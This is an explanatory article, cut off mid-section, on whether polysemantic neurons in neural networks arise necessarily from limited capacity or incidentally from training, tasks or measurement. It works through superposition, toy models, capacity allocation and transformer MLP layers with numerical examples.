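# Is polysemanticity essential or incidental in neural networks that turn varied signals into decisions?

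## Neurons, features and polysemanticity

An artificial neural network is a program that uses layers of small numerical units, called neurons, to turn an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Nobody assigns the neurons their roles. Training adjusts the connections between them over many examples to improve the outputs, and researchers then inspect the trained network to find out what each neuron responds to. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a particular angle, while others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several things with no obvious connection. Polysemantic neurons complicate interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its outputs, because researchers can't tell from such a neuron's activity which of those things is present.

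### What a neuron computes

A neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

activation = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, one for "wheels below" and one for "windows above", each 1 if present and 0 if not. Both weights are 2 and the bias is −3. With wheels and windows together, the sum is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the activation is 1. With only one of them, the sum is 2 − 3 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the neuron acts as a crude car detector. These numbers are invented, but *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports a neuron of this kind in the image classifier InceptionV1 that combined wheels at the bottom of its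 field of view with windows at the top.

Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and no neuron could stay inactive when its input is below a threshold.

### Features and the cat-and-car neuron

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents and uses, such as "is a car" or "is French text", but the term is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The one they had in mind as they wrote was roughly that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron. This definition assumes that features stop sharing neurons once the network is large enough, which is part of what is in dispute. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes concepts from features.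 It uses "concept" for a reusable unit of information, which need not have a name in any human language, and "feature" for the structure inside the network that tracks the concept and affects related behaviour.

The best-known polysemantic neuron is unit 55 in a middle layer of InceptionV1. Researchers can see what such a unit responds to by searching a collection of photographs for those that activate it most, or by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step to raise the activation. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used the second method and added a term that rewards differences among the resulting images, so that they would not all look the same. For unit 55, the images showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues later described the neuron as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They wrote that this was "not some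 subtle shared feature", since the generated images contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. One of them, Nick Cammarata, has since reanalysed the early vision examples and now attributes this neuron's responses to a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026).

A neuron is monosemantic if it has one meaning, however broad, and polysemantic if it responds to or represents two or more unrelated features. Barez and colleagues set a stricter test for polysemanticity. The neuron's activation must be large for two distinct concepts, and changing that activation must alter the network's behaviour with respect to both. A neuron that fires on car fronts would fail this test if that firing had no effect later in the network.

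A neuron that responds to varied inputs is not polysemantic if one short description covers them all and predicts its response to new ones. A neuron for "any vehicle", for example, would fire on bicycles, trams and lorries, and also on a vehicle nobody has tried yet. *Feature Visualization* contains a real case, a unit that responds to many kinds of balls. Olah and colleagues describe another, a neuron for dog heads in any pose, which receives input from separate pathways for heads facing left and right. They call such neurons multifaceted. A neuron for "cat faces or car fronts" is different because its description is only a list, and knowing some of the items does not help predict others.

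Anyone can join two items with an "or" and call the result a concept, so whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on which groupings one accepts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, and add that responses which look unrelated may turn out to share a regularity once the computation they support is better understood. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) gives the borderline example of a neuron that fires on closely related idioms in two languages, which could be counted as having one meaning or two. The V shape is a harder case. If the neuron tracks a shape found on both cats and cars, it was always monosemantic, and the original observers lacked the right word for what it detects.

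Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which nobody can interpret separately.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

Polysemanticity is a property of individual neurons, while superposition occurs when a whole layer, or any other space of activations, holds more features than it has dimensions. Researchers often mention the two together and sometimes treat them as the same thing.

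Neurons and features are related geometrically. The activations of a layer with two neurons are a pair of numbers, which define a point on a plane with one axis for each neuron. A layer of 1,000 neurons gives a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A feature is usually defined as a direction in this space, and the further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A monosemantic neuron then corresponds to a feature whose direction runs along that neuron's axis.

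Two features fit on the plane at right angles without disturbing each other, but three cannot. If three are placed at equal angles of 120 degrees, the presence of one at strength 1 produces a reading of −0.5 on each of the others, which a ReLU can remove. If two are present at once, each one's reading drops from 1 to 0.5. If all three are present, their contributions cancel exactly, and the layer's activations are the same as when none is present. This error, called interference, stays small only while features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present, so few occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed that small trained networks adopt such arrangements.

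When a layer holds more features than it has neurons, some of those features must share neurons. But shared neurons don't imply that a layer has more features than neurons, as Neel Nanda notes in a line from his glossary of the field that Lawrence Chan quotes in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*. The feature count also doesn't determine which features share a neuron. If they were always closely related, an observer might describe every neuron as broad instead of polysemantic.

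Chan gives three ways in which neurons can be polysemantic with no superposition at all.

**Features at right angles that do not line up with neurons.** Take two neurons and two features, "cat" and "car", and let the layer compute

neuron 1 = 0.8 × cat + 0.6 × car
neuron 2 = −0.6 × cat + 0.8 × car

| Image contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat only | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| car only | 0.6 | 0.8 |
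| both | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 fires on cats and on cars, so an observer who looked at it alone would call it polysemantic. There are only as many features as neurons, though, and no information has been lost. The next layer can recover the exact value of "cat" by computing 0.8 × neuron 1 − 0.6 × neuron 2, and the exact value of "car" by computing 0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2. The features are only rotated about 37 degrees from the neuron axes.

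A ReLU would change the −0.6 in the first row to zero, and the same two formulas would then give 0.64 for cat and 0.48 for car on an image with no car in it. Adding a bias of 1 to both neurons and subtracting it in the next layer would prevent this error by keeping all the numbers positive, but a layout with one feature per neuron doesn't need the bias. A nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately therefore gives some reason to expect features to line up with neurons. Interpretability researchers say that a layer with such a function has a privileged basis.

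Chan suggests several reasons why features may still fail to line up with neurons. Training can settle on a solution that is good but not the best. Features that usually occur together may end up on one neuron. Or the task may call for a mixture of features, as multiplication does. A small network can approximate x × y by using the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. With x = 3 and y = 2, this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. Chan trained a network of four neurons to multiply, and it learned roughly this method, with neurons that depend on x + y or x − y. Someone who varied x and y one at a time would find a neuron that responds to both and might call it polysemantic. One could equally call the sum and the difference the natural features here, and Chan has some sympathy for that view.

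**Nonlinear representations.** A network can represent features without giving each one its own direction. A single neuron could in principle output 1 for a cat and 2 for a car, and later layers could tell them apart by the size of the output. Chan's definition of superposition excludes this case because it requires each feature to have its own direction. As evidence that real networks don't rely only on directions, Chan cites an experiment on InceptionV1 in which multiplying all the activations of one layer by a constant changed the network's label for a picture from "cougar" to "fire screen". If only directions carried meaning, the multiplication should have made the same features stronger or weaker together. Still, Chan thinks it plausible that linear features account for the vast majority of what networks do, and points to the success of methods that assume them.

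**Compositional codes without features.** Four on/off neurons have sixteen joint patterns, enough to give each combination of four colours and four shapes its own. Each neuron is then on for an arbitrary half of the objects, and no neuron or direction has to represent "red" or "square". Chan has in mind networks that memorise data this way, with something like a binary lookup code. The terminology is unsettled. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, classes the same type of code for coloured shapes as maximal superposition, since it represents more objects than there are neurons. Olah reserves "composition" for a code with one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, in which every neuron is monosemantic and a red square activates two of them.

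Chan's list shows what is possible but gives little indication of how often it happens. Chan had no concrete demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and thought that superposition probably caused a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity people observe. Still, a polysemantic neuron alone is not evidence that a network has too few neurons to give each feature its own.

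### Neurons and the residual stream in a transformer

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, which nearly all use an architecture called the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its results back. Within a layer, a part called attention carries information from one token to another, and a part called the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each token separately:

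new stream = old stream + W₂ σ(W₁ × old stream + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are biases, and σ is the nonlinear function. The neurons are the numbers that come out of σ. Each has a fixed set of input weights and a fixed output vector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes an MLP neuron as adding its activation times its output vector to the residual stream. If the vector begins (0.5, −1, 0) and the activation is 2, the neuron adds (1, −2, 0) to those three positions. One can therefore study a neuron's meaning by looking at what makes it fire or at what it adds when it does. Many current models use a gated version in which the activation is the product of two such computations, and their neurons can take sizeable negative values as well as positive ones.

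Unlike neurons, the individual positions of the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. If an invertible linear transformation scrambles all the coordinates and the weights that follow undo it, the model behaves identically. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a single position is polysemantic, and Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for places where a nonlinear function singles out the axes.

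Superposition can occur in either the stream or the MLP layer, and evidence about one does not carry over to the other. Barez and colleagues note that the MLP layer is typically much wider than the stream. If a stream had 1,000 dimensions and its MLP layer had 4,000 neurons, each with a single meaning and its own output vector, the stream would carry 4,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. That would be heavy superposition, even though no neuron in the layer would be polysemantic.

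A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations at one chosen place as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026) recount in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that researchers adopted the method because so many neurons seemed to fire on unrelated inputs. Another reason was that the dictionary's features were often easier to describe than the neurons. Barez and colleagues caution that methods of this kind can recover interpretable features even without superposition, so a sparse autoencoder's success does not prove that the activations were in superposition.

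## The claim and what its rivals predict

Calling polysemantic neurons essential could mean three things. The any-size claim is that no network, however large, could perform as well without them. The same-size claim is that no network with the same number of neurons could. The usefulness claim is only that polysemantic neurons help, and that another design could provide the same benefit. A larger network with single-meaning neurons and equal performance would refute the any-size claim but not the same-size claim.

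### Who claims what

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025), which compares two layers of an image classifier, comes close to the any-size claim. It calls polysemanticity "fundamental to how deep networks create abstract representations" on the grounds that deeper layers pack complex concepts into fewer neurons. Saving neurons matters only when neurons are scarce, so this reason supports the same-size claim at most. An informal version of the argument in online discussion holds that sharing is necessary for capable AI because models meet more features than they have neurons, and that sharing could let small networks match larger ones. This version has the same weakness, because if a larger network could do as well without sharing, then sharing saves neurons but is not necessary for performing well.

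Taken literally, the any-size claim is false for any task with a finite number of possible inputs. Any network that does such a task could be replaced by one with a separate neuron for each input, connected to the output the original network gives for that input. Each neuron would have one meaning, and the two networks would always give the same output. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, this would take about 10²³⁶ neurons, so a defender of the claim has to limit it to networks that people could build and train.

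Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks, which process their input one time step after another, on 11 cognitive tasks. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, and others used tanh, which levels off at both ends. They then looked at two of the tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two overlapping stimuli was stronger. In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons specialised in one of these two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh networks.

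Saha and colleagues also switched off the neurons assigned to each task and scored how selectively this impaired that task. The score was 0.59 for softplus and zero for tanh. When they rotated the tanh networks' activation space and removed directions instead of neurons, the score rose to 0.37, and a less restricted linear transformation raised it to 0.47. The tanh networks had therefore kept the tasks at least partly separate, but along directions that did not align with individual neurons. For these two tasks, much of the mixing came from the activation function rather than the tasks themselves. The result doesn't settle the any-size claim, because the two tasks share no computation, and a neuron that serves only one task may still respond to several unrelated features within it.

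The same-size claim has a more developed basis. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte and colleagues, 2024) gives the "classic origin story", in which the data contain more features than the network has neurons, so features have to share neurons. The result is called "necessary polysemanticity" in the code repository for this line of work, *Incidental Polysemanticity*. Zhao (2026) is more guarded, writing in *From Approximation to Emergence* that polysemanticity "may be an efficient coding strategy under dimension pressure". The caution makes sense because a network that is short of neurons can also drop some features, so sharing is necessary only if dropping them would make the network worse.

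In support of the claim that polysemanticity is useful, *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) cites an observation that single-meaning neurons tended to become polysemantic during training, and takes it as a hint that polysemantic neurons may help performance. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) offers a theoretical account of the advantages of polysemantic neurons for learning. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that such claims depend on which resource one counts, because a narrower layer may need more numerical precision, or more arithmetic afterwards to read the features back. Shi, Li and colleagues do not consider general benefits for generalisation, robustness or learning from fewer examples to be established.

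Cammarata rejects the premise that most neurons are polysemantic and argues that the field misread its best-known examples. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, concede that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic". *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), tests how many neurons per token a language model needs to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. This result bears on how many neurons one would have to read to follow a prediction, and only indirectly on how many meanings each neuron has.

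### Compression that discards and compression that shares

A network can compress its signals by abstraction, which discards distinctions that don't affect the task, or by superposition, which keeps the distinctions and stores them in shared units. People often argue that polysemanticity is essential because a network must compress varied signals to reach one decision, and compression mixes them together. This argument doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of compression.

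Consider an alarm with three on/off sensors for smoke, heat and gas. The sensors have eight joint states, and the alarm has two possible actions: it sounds if at least two sensors are on and stays silent otherwise. One neuron can make this decision:

alarm neuron = ReLU(smoke + heat + gas − 1)

Any positive value sounds the alarm. The neuron fires in four sensor states: smoke with heat, smoke with gas, heat with gas, and all three. It has a single meaning, "at least two sensors are on," though someone who saw only the list of states might call it polysemantic. The network therefore compresses eight states into two actions with a single neuron that isn't polysemantic.

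Now suppose that one later part of the system closes the gas valve when the gas sensor is on, another opens a vent when there is smoke without heat, and a third records which sensors fired. The alarm neuron's output isn't enough for these jobs, because it is the same for smoke with heat as for heat with gas. The layer has to distinguish all eight states. If it has three neurons, each can represent one sensor. Eight states allow 2⁸ = 256 yes/no rules, and later layers could compute any of them from these three single-meaning neurons.

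Sharing becomes necessary only when the layer has fewer than three neurons. A single neuron can still hold everything if it computes 4 × smoke + 2 × heat + gas:

| Smoke | Heat | Gas | Alarm neuron | Packed neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

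The packed neuron responds to smoke, heat and gas without losing information, but its value is awkward to read. The alarm should sound at 3, stay silent at 4 and sound again at 5, so a simple threshold no longer works. The gas sensor is on whenever the value is odd, and recovering that with one layer of ReLU neurons takes a zigzag function, which seven of them can produce. The packed neuron also has to be precise enough to keep eight values apart. Shi and colleagues give the general limit. If each of m neurons ranges from −R to R and later layers can distinguish steps of size δ, the layer has at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ distinguishable states. With one neuron, R = 3.5 and δ = 1, the limit is exactly eight, and rearranging the features cannot raise it.

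With two neurons, the layer could place the three sensors 120 degrees apart, but their signals would then cancel out when all three were active, and the alarm would not sound in the most dangerous state. Superposition suits features that rarely occur together, but this decision depends on the sensors being active at the same time.

To make a decision, a network needs only the distinctions that would change its action, so having to compress varied signals does not by itself produce polysemantic neurons. The argument must also assume that the network's tasks together require more separate features than it has neurons. This may well be false for a network that makes one narrow decision. It is more plausible for a language model, because which details of a passage matter depends on what text comes next.

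### Five explanations

This further premise is the core of the capacity explanation, which holds that features share neurons because a model has more useful features than neurons. Sharing does little harm when features are rare. Two independent features that are each present in one input in 100 occur together in only one in 10,000, so letting them share may hurt performance less than dropping either. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out the best allocation of capacity in a toy model. The best allocation tends to represent the most important features separately, make less important ones share, and leave out the least important. Extra neurons might therefore go to features that the model previously ignored, so sharing need not fall straight away.

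The required-mixing explanation holds that neurons respond to several things because the task demands combinations or abstractions. Chan's multiplying network, whose neurons depended on x + y or x − y, is a small example. Neuroscientists call responses to combinations of variables mixed selectivity. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) summarises their theoretical argument that nonlinear mixing makes the joint activity of many neurons "high dimensional, flexible, and expressive". For example, it lets a later neuron detect when exactly one of two sensors is on, which no weighted sum of single-sensor neurons can do. But mixed responses don't prove that a task required them. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) shows that mixing can save energy even when the task calls for no nonlinear combination, depending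 on the range of values the variables take.

A third possibility, the training-accident explanation, is that training leaves features on the same neuron for no good reason. Random starting weights can place two features close to one neuron, and noise or a penalty on activity during training can then keep them there even when other neurons are free. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) adds dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training and so encourages networks to store features redundantly. This explanation also covers flawed architectures, and Cammarata blames one for the messiest layers of InceptionV1.

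Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to generalisation, in which a neuron's several responses all develop from one original meaning. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step was small, but someone who saw only the finished neuron would find two of its responses hard to connect.

Under the measurement explanation, the several meanings come from the tool, the threshold or the observer's choice of concepts. A reader commenting on *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* imagines a model that tracks the entropy of a physical system. Its signal rises when the system gets warmer or when two separate gases mix, so a researcher who knew little thermodynamics would call it polysemantic. The number of meanings also depends on how weak a response one counts. Cammarata describes a neuron for the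 Titanic that responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines.

Of these five explanations, only required mixing could support the any-size claim, and only if the mixed neurons had no single meaning. A neuron that detects "at least two sensors are on", for example, combines signals but has a single meaning. The capacity explanation supports the same-size claim and implies that the any-size claim is false. If training accidents fully explained polysemanticity, both claims would be false.

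### Where the predictions differ

Several entries in the table are inferences from an explanation, and its proponents have not necessarily stated them.

| | Capacity | Required mixing | Training accident | Generalisation | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More neurons | Sharing falls once the useful features have room | Mixing remains | Chance overlaps become rarer but continue when neurons are plentiful | Broad neurons split into narrower, related ones | No change unless the tool changes |
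| Rarer features | More sharing | Little change while the task still needs the combination | More overlaps survive, because they seldom cause errors | Rare cases join a broader, related neuron | Small samples miss more of a neuron's responses |
| Are the shared meanings related? | Often not; features that seldom meet share best | Yes, through the task | No, except by chance | Yes, through the original meaning | Yes, once someone finds the right description |
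| Do training runs agree? | On how much sharing occurs, less on which features share | On which combinations the network needs | Not on which features share | On the main meanings, less on the offshoots | Results vary with the tool more than with the run |
| Cost of removing sharing at fixed size | High: the network loses features or makes more errors | High | Little or none | Some: the network loses cases that the broad neuron covered | None to the extent that there was no sharing; forcing a change may still do harm |
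| Better measurement | Unrelated meanings remain | A rule that joins the responses appears | Unrelated meanings remain | The link between the meanings appears | Most of the polysemanticity disappears |

Making features rarer cannot distinguish the capacity explanation from the accident explanation, since both predict that more features will share neurons. Differences between training runs don't distinguish them either, because a network with too few neurons can often pack its features in many almost equally good ways.

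The claim and its rivals predict different effects on performance when sharing is removed without enlarging the network. If features share neurons because the network has too few, giving each neuron one meaning should lose information that the network was using. If they share by accident, performance should hardly change. Equal performance after the change would be strong evidence against the same-size claim, provided the shared meanings had been removed and not moved into activations too weak for the researchers to count. A drop in performance would be weaker evidence for the claim, since the training method might have hurt performance in some other way. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that existing experiments have conflicting results and consider the matter unsettled.

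In toy networks, adding neurons is a good way to test whether limited capacity causes polysemanticity, because researchers choose the features and know when there are enough neurons for all of them. If individual neurons still represent several features at that point, limited capacity cannot be the cause. Nobody has the full list of features in a trained language model, so polysemanticity might persist in a larger model only because that model has learned more features.

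The generalisation account predicts that a neuron's meanings will be related, whereas the capacity and accident accounts do not. On Cammarata's account, a network with less room has coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while under superposition it would combine unrelated things. People are good at finding connections after the fact, which weakens this test. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which the inputs that most strongly activated random directions in a network's activation space looked coherent about as often as those for real neurons. A fair test would therefore compare a neuron's meanings with groups of meanings drawn at random.

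More than one explanation can be true of the same network. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* presents accidental sharing as a "non-mutually exclusive" addition to the capacity account, and poor measurement could inflate the count of polysemantic neurons whatever the cause. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, discuss several of these causes as competing hypotheses and adopt the capacity account as their working assumption. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

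## Mathematical arguments that limited size forces neurons to be shared

### Counting features against neurons

The capacity explanation rests on a counting argument. If a layer has fewer than N neurons but represents N features, each of which changes the activity of at least one neuron, then at least one neuron must respond to two or more features. Princeton University's *Theory of Deep Learning*, a set of course notes, makes the same point about directions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, so if a layer stores more than d features in that space, some of their directions overlap and those features interfere.

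The argument is valid, but it assumes that the layer represents all N features. A layer with too few neurons can also drop features or merge them into coarser ones. For example, a layer might have three neurons for four features: spaniels, terriers, cars and trams. Terriers and trams could share a neuron, but the layer could also drop trams or merge spaniels and terriers into "dog". Merging is closer to what Cammarata thinks trained networks do. After dropping or merging, each neuron has one meaning. Merging doesn't hurt performance if the network only has to tell animals from vehicles, but it does if the network has to name the breed.

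Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, set out a general theory of how networks store more features than they have neurons. The first step uses identifiability theory, which studies when a learned representation must match the hidden causes of the data. This theory implies that a network trained to classify recovers the true features up to a linear mixture. A mixture squeezed into fewer dimensions can't be undone in general, so the second step uses compressed sensing, which recovers a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. The third step tests whether people can understand the recovered features.

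*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), a preprint of this work by the same researchers, reports that adding an image model's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball gave a sum close to its activations for a picture of both. The preprint calls it "most likely" that the world has more possible features than a network has neurons. It also requires every feature to matter for the task, which rules out dropping or merging features from the start. The theory therefore explains how a network can share neurons, but not why it would have to.

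### Storing features in too few dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built a toy model in which the number of features is known and training determines whether to drop them or store them together. The network compresses n features into m hidden dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of feature values, and each column of the table W is one feature's direction in the hidden space. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h lies along each of those directions. Training minimises the squared errors, each weighted by the importance Iᵢ of its feature:

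loss = sum over inputs and features of Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. One experiment used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the features were always present, the network gave the five most important ones directions at right angles to each other and dropped the other 15. As features became rarer, the network stored more of them in overlapping directions, beginning with the less important ones. A version without the final ReLU kept only the top five features at every level of sparsity.

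The smallest case, with two features and one dimension, shows why sparsity matters. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or store both in opposite directions with W = [1, −1], which gives h = x₁ − x₂. With sharing, the reconstruction is exact when only one feature is present, because the ReLU sets the other feature's negative output to zero. When both are present, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. If both features have importance 1 and each is present with probability p, the average loss is p/3 − p²/4 for dropping one and p²/3 for sharing without a bias.

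| Probability that a feature is present | Average loss if one is dropped | Average loss if they share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing becomes better once p falls below 4/7, or about 57%. Each loss changes gradually with p, but the better arrangement switches abruptly at that point. Elhage and colleagues found a similarly sharp switch in trained networks, which they call a phase change. At p = 0.1, sharing is better unless one feature is more than about 17 times as important as the other. Above that ratio, the network does better to drop the less important feature.

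With five equally important features in two dimensions, each present 5% of the time, the best arrangement of feature directions was a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, and the others are 144° apart. If each direction is a vector of length 1 and only the first feature is present, at full strength, the reading is 1 for that feature, cos 72° = 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and cos 144° = −0.81 for each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings but leaves the two false readings of 0.31.

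A negative bias can remove those as well, but it makes features at partial strength read too low. Lengthening the arrows by 20% and adding a bias of −0.45 would bring the neighbours' readings to zero and keep the first feature's reading at 1, but the same feature at half strength would read 0.28 instead of 0.5. The trained networks used only a slight negative bias, with arrows a little longer than 1.

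Errors are much larger when two features are present together. If the first and third features of the unadjusted pentagon are both at full strength, the network's output is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 for each of them. For the absent second feature, which lies between them, it is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, about three times as high. If the features are independent, though, only 2.3% of inputs contain two or more of the five. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features sufficiently rare, the network dropped it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs.

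The toy network placed features that tend to occur together at right angles where it could, and side by side where it couldn't. When it had even less room, it merged a pair into their average direction, (a + b)/√2, and lost the difference between them. Features that never occurred together were the most likely to interfere with each other. Even this simple network dropped, shared or merged features depending on their frequency, importance and correlation. Its training task, reproducing every feature, also favoured keeping as many as possible, whereas training an ordinary classifier doesn't reward keeping a feature that its labels don't depend on.

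### From shared dimensions to shared neurons

Like the residual stream, this toy model's hidden space has no neurons, so the model demonstrates superposition but not polysemantic neurons. Its output depends only on WᵀW, which stays the same when all the feature directions rotate together, so the pentagon can sit at any angle to the axes.

Elhage and colleagues therefore put a second ReLU in the hidden layer:

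h = ReLU(Wx)
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

They trained this version with ten features and five neurons 1,000 times at each level of sparsity and kept the network with the lowest loss. Features now lined up with neurons. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, some neurons, and eventually many, represented several. At intermediate levels, the same network contained both kinds. But the hidden ReLU does nothing useful in this task. If the layer has a bias, training raises it until every neuron stays positive, so the ReLU has no effect.

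A further version gives the hidden neurons a job. The network has to output the absolute value of each feature, which can now be negative, and the standard way to compute it uses two neurons:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Elhage and colleagues trained this network with 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to compute the absolute values of 20 features exactly without sharing neurons. When features were common, each neuron again represented one feature. When features were rare, neurons represented several, and the network approximated the absolute values of more than 20 features. Many of these neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations would see only the feature with the large weight.

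The weights show how such sharing can work. One neuron computes roughly ReLU(2a − b/2), and its output is multiplied by 0.5 for |a| and by 2 for |b|. If b is −1 and a is absent, the neuron's value is 0.5, which adds the correct 1 to |b| and a small error of 0.25 to |a|. If a is 1 and b is absent, its value is 2, which adds the correct 1 to |a| but an error of 4 to |b|. Sharing therefore also takes up part of a second neuron, which cancels that error by pushing |b| far below zero whenever a is positive, so that the final ReLU outputs zero.

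### Dividing up a limited capacity

Scherlis and colleagues asked how a network should divide its limited dimensions among features. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the feature's direction and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a dropped feature has 0. In the pentagon, each feature's capacity is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 2/5. The five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions, and no arrangement can exceed that total.

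The best way to divide capacity among features is to give each additional amount to the feature where it reduces the loss most. If each increase in a feature's capacity reduces the loss less than the previous one, several features can end up with a fraction of a dimension each. If each increase reduces the loss more, every feature gets a whole dimension or nothing.

Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, using neurons that square their inputs. Here vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The best capacity is

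Cᵢ = (k − 1)/(k − 3) × vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3)

with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. The threshold λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. The kurtosis k measures how heavily a feature's variation depends on rare, extreme values. It is 3 for a bell curve, and 30 for a feature that follows a bell curve in one input out of ten and is zero in the rest. The formula applies when k is above 3. At 3 or below, features never share.

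Suppose there are five features, three neurons and a kurtosis of 11, which makes λ = 1:

| Importance | Capacity at k = 11 | Capacity at k ≤ 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The two most important features get a dimension each, the next two share one, and the network drops the last. With a fourth neuron, λ falls, and the first four features get a whole dimension each while the fifth still gets none. There are then more features than neurons but no sharing, so a shortage of neurons doesn't always make sharing worthwhile.

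These capacities also describe directions, not individual neurons. The network sums the squares of its neurons' inputs, which gives the squared length of Wx, and rotation doesn't change that length. Scherlis and colleagues also trained networks with other activation functions and found that the same pattern of whole, shared and dropped features predicted those networks' behaviour.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses a toy model similar to that of Elhage and colleagues to explain why the errors of language models fall so regularly with size. When the toy model represents only the most frequent features, its loss depends on how common the ignored features are, so it follows a regular curve only if their frequencies do. When the model represents nearly all the features in overlapping directions, the loss is largely independent of the frequencies and falls in proportion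 to 1/m, where m is the model's width, or number of dimensions. A likely reason is that two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, which is 0.01 in 100 dimensions and 0.001 in 1,000.

At equal width, the toy models with more superposition had lower loss, and the language models tested matched the predictions for heavy superposition. This supports the idea that sharing helps at a fixed size. But the errors come from the overlap and shrink as the model widens, so the result doesn't show that sharing is useful in itself. In a transformer, the model dimension is the width of the residual stream, so the finding also provides little evidence about whether neurons in the MLP layers have several meanings.

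### Computing with fewer neurons than features

Storing features is easier than computing new ones from them. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a network that has to detect every pair of features occurring together. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

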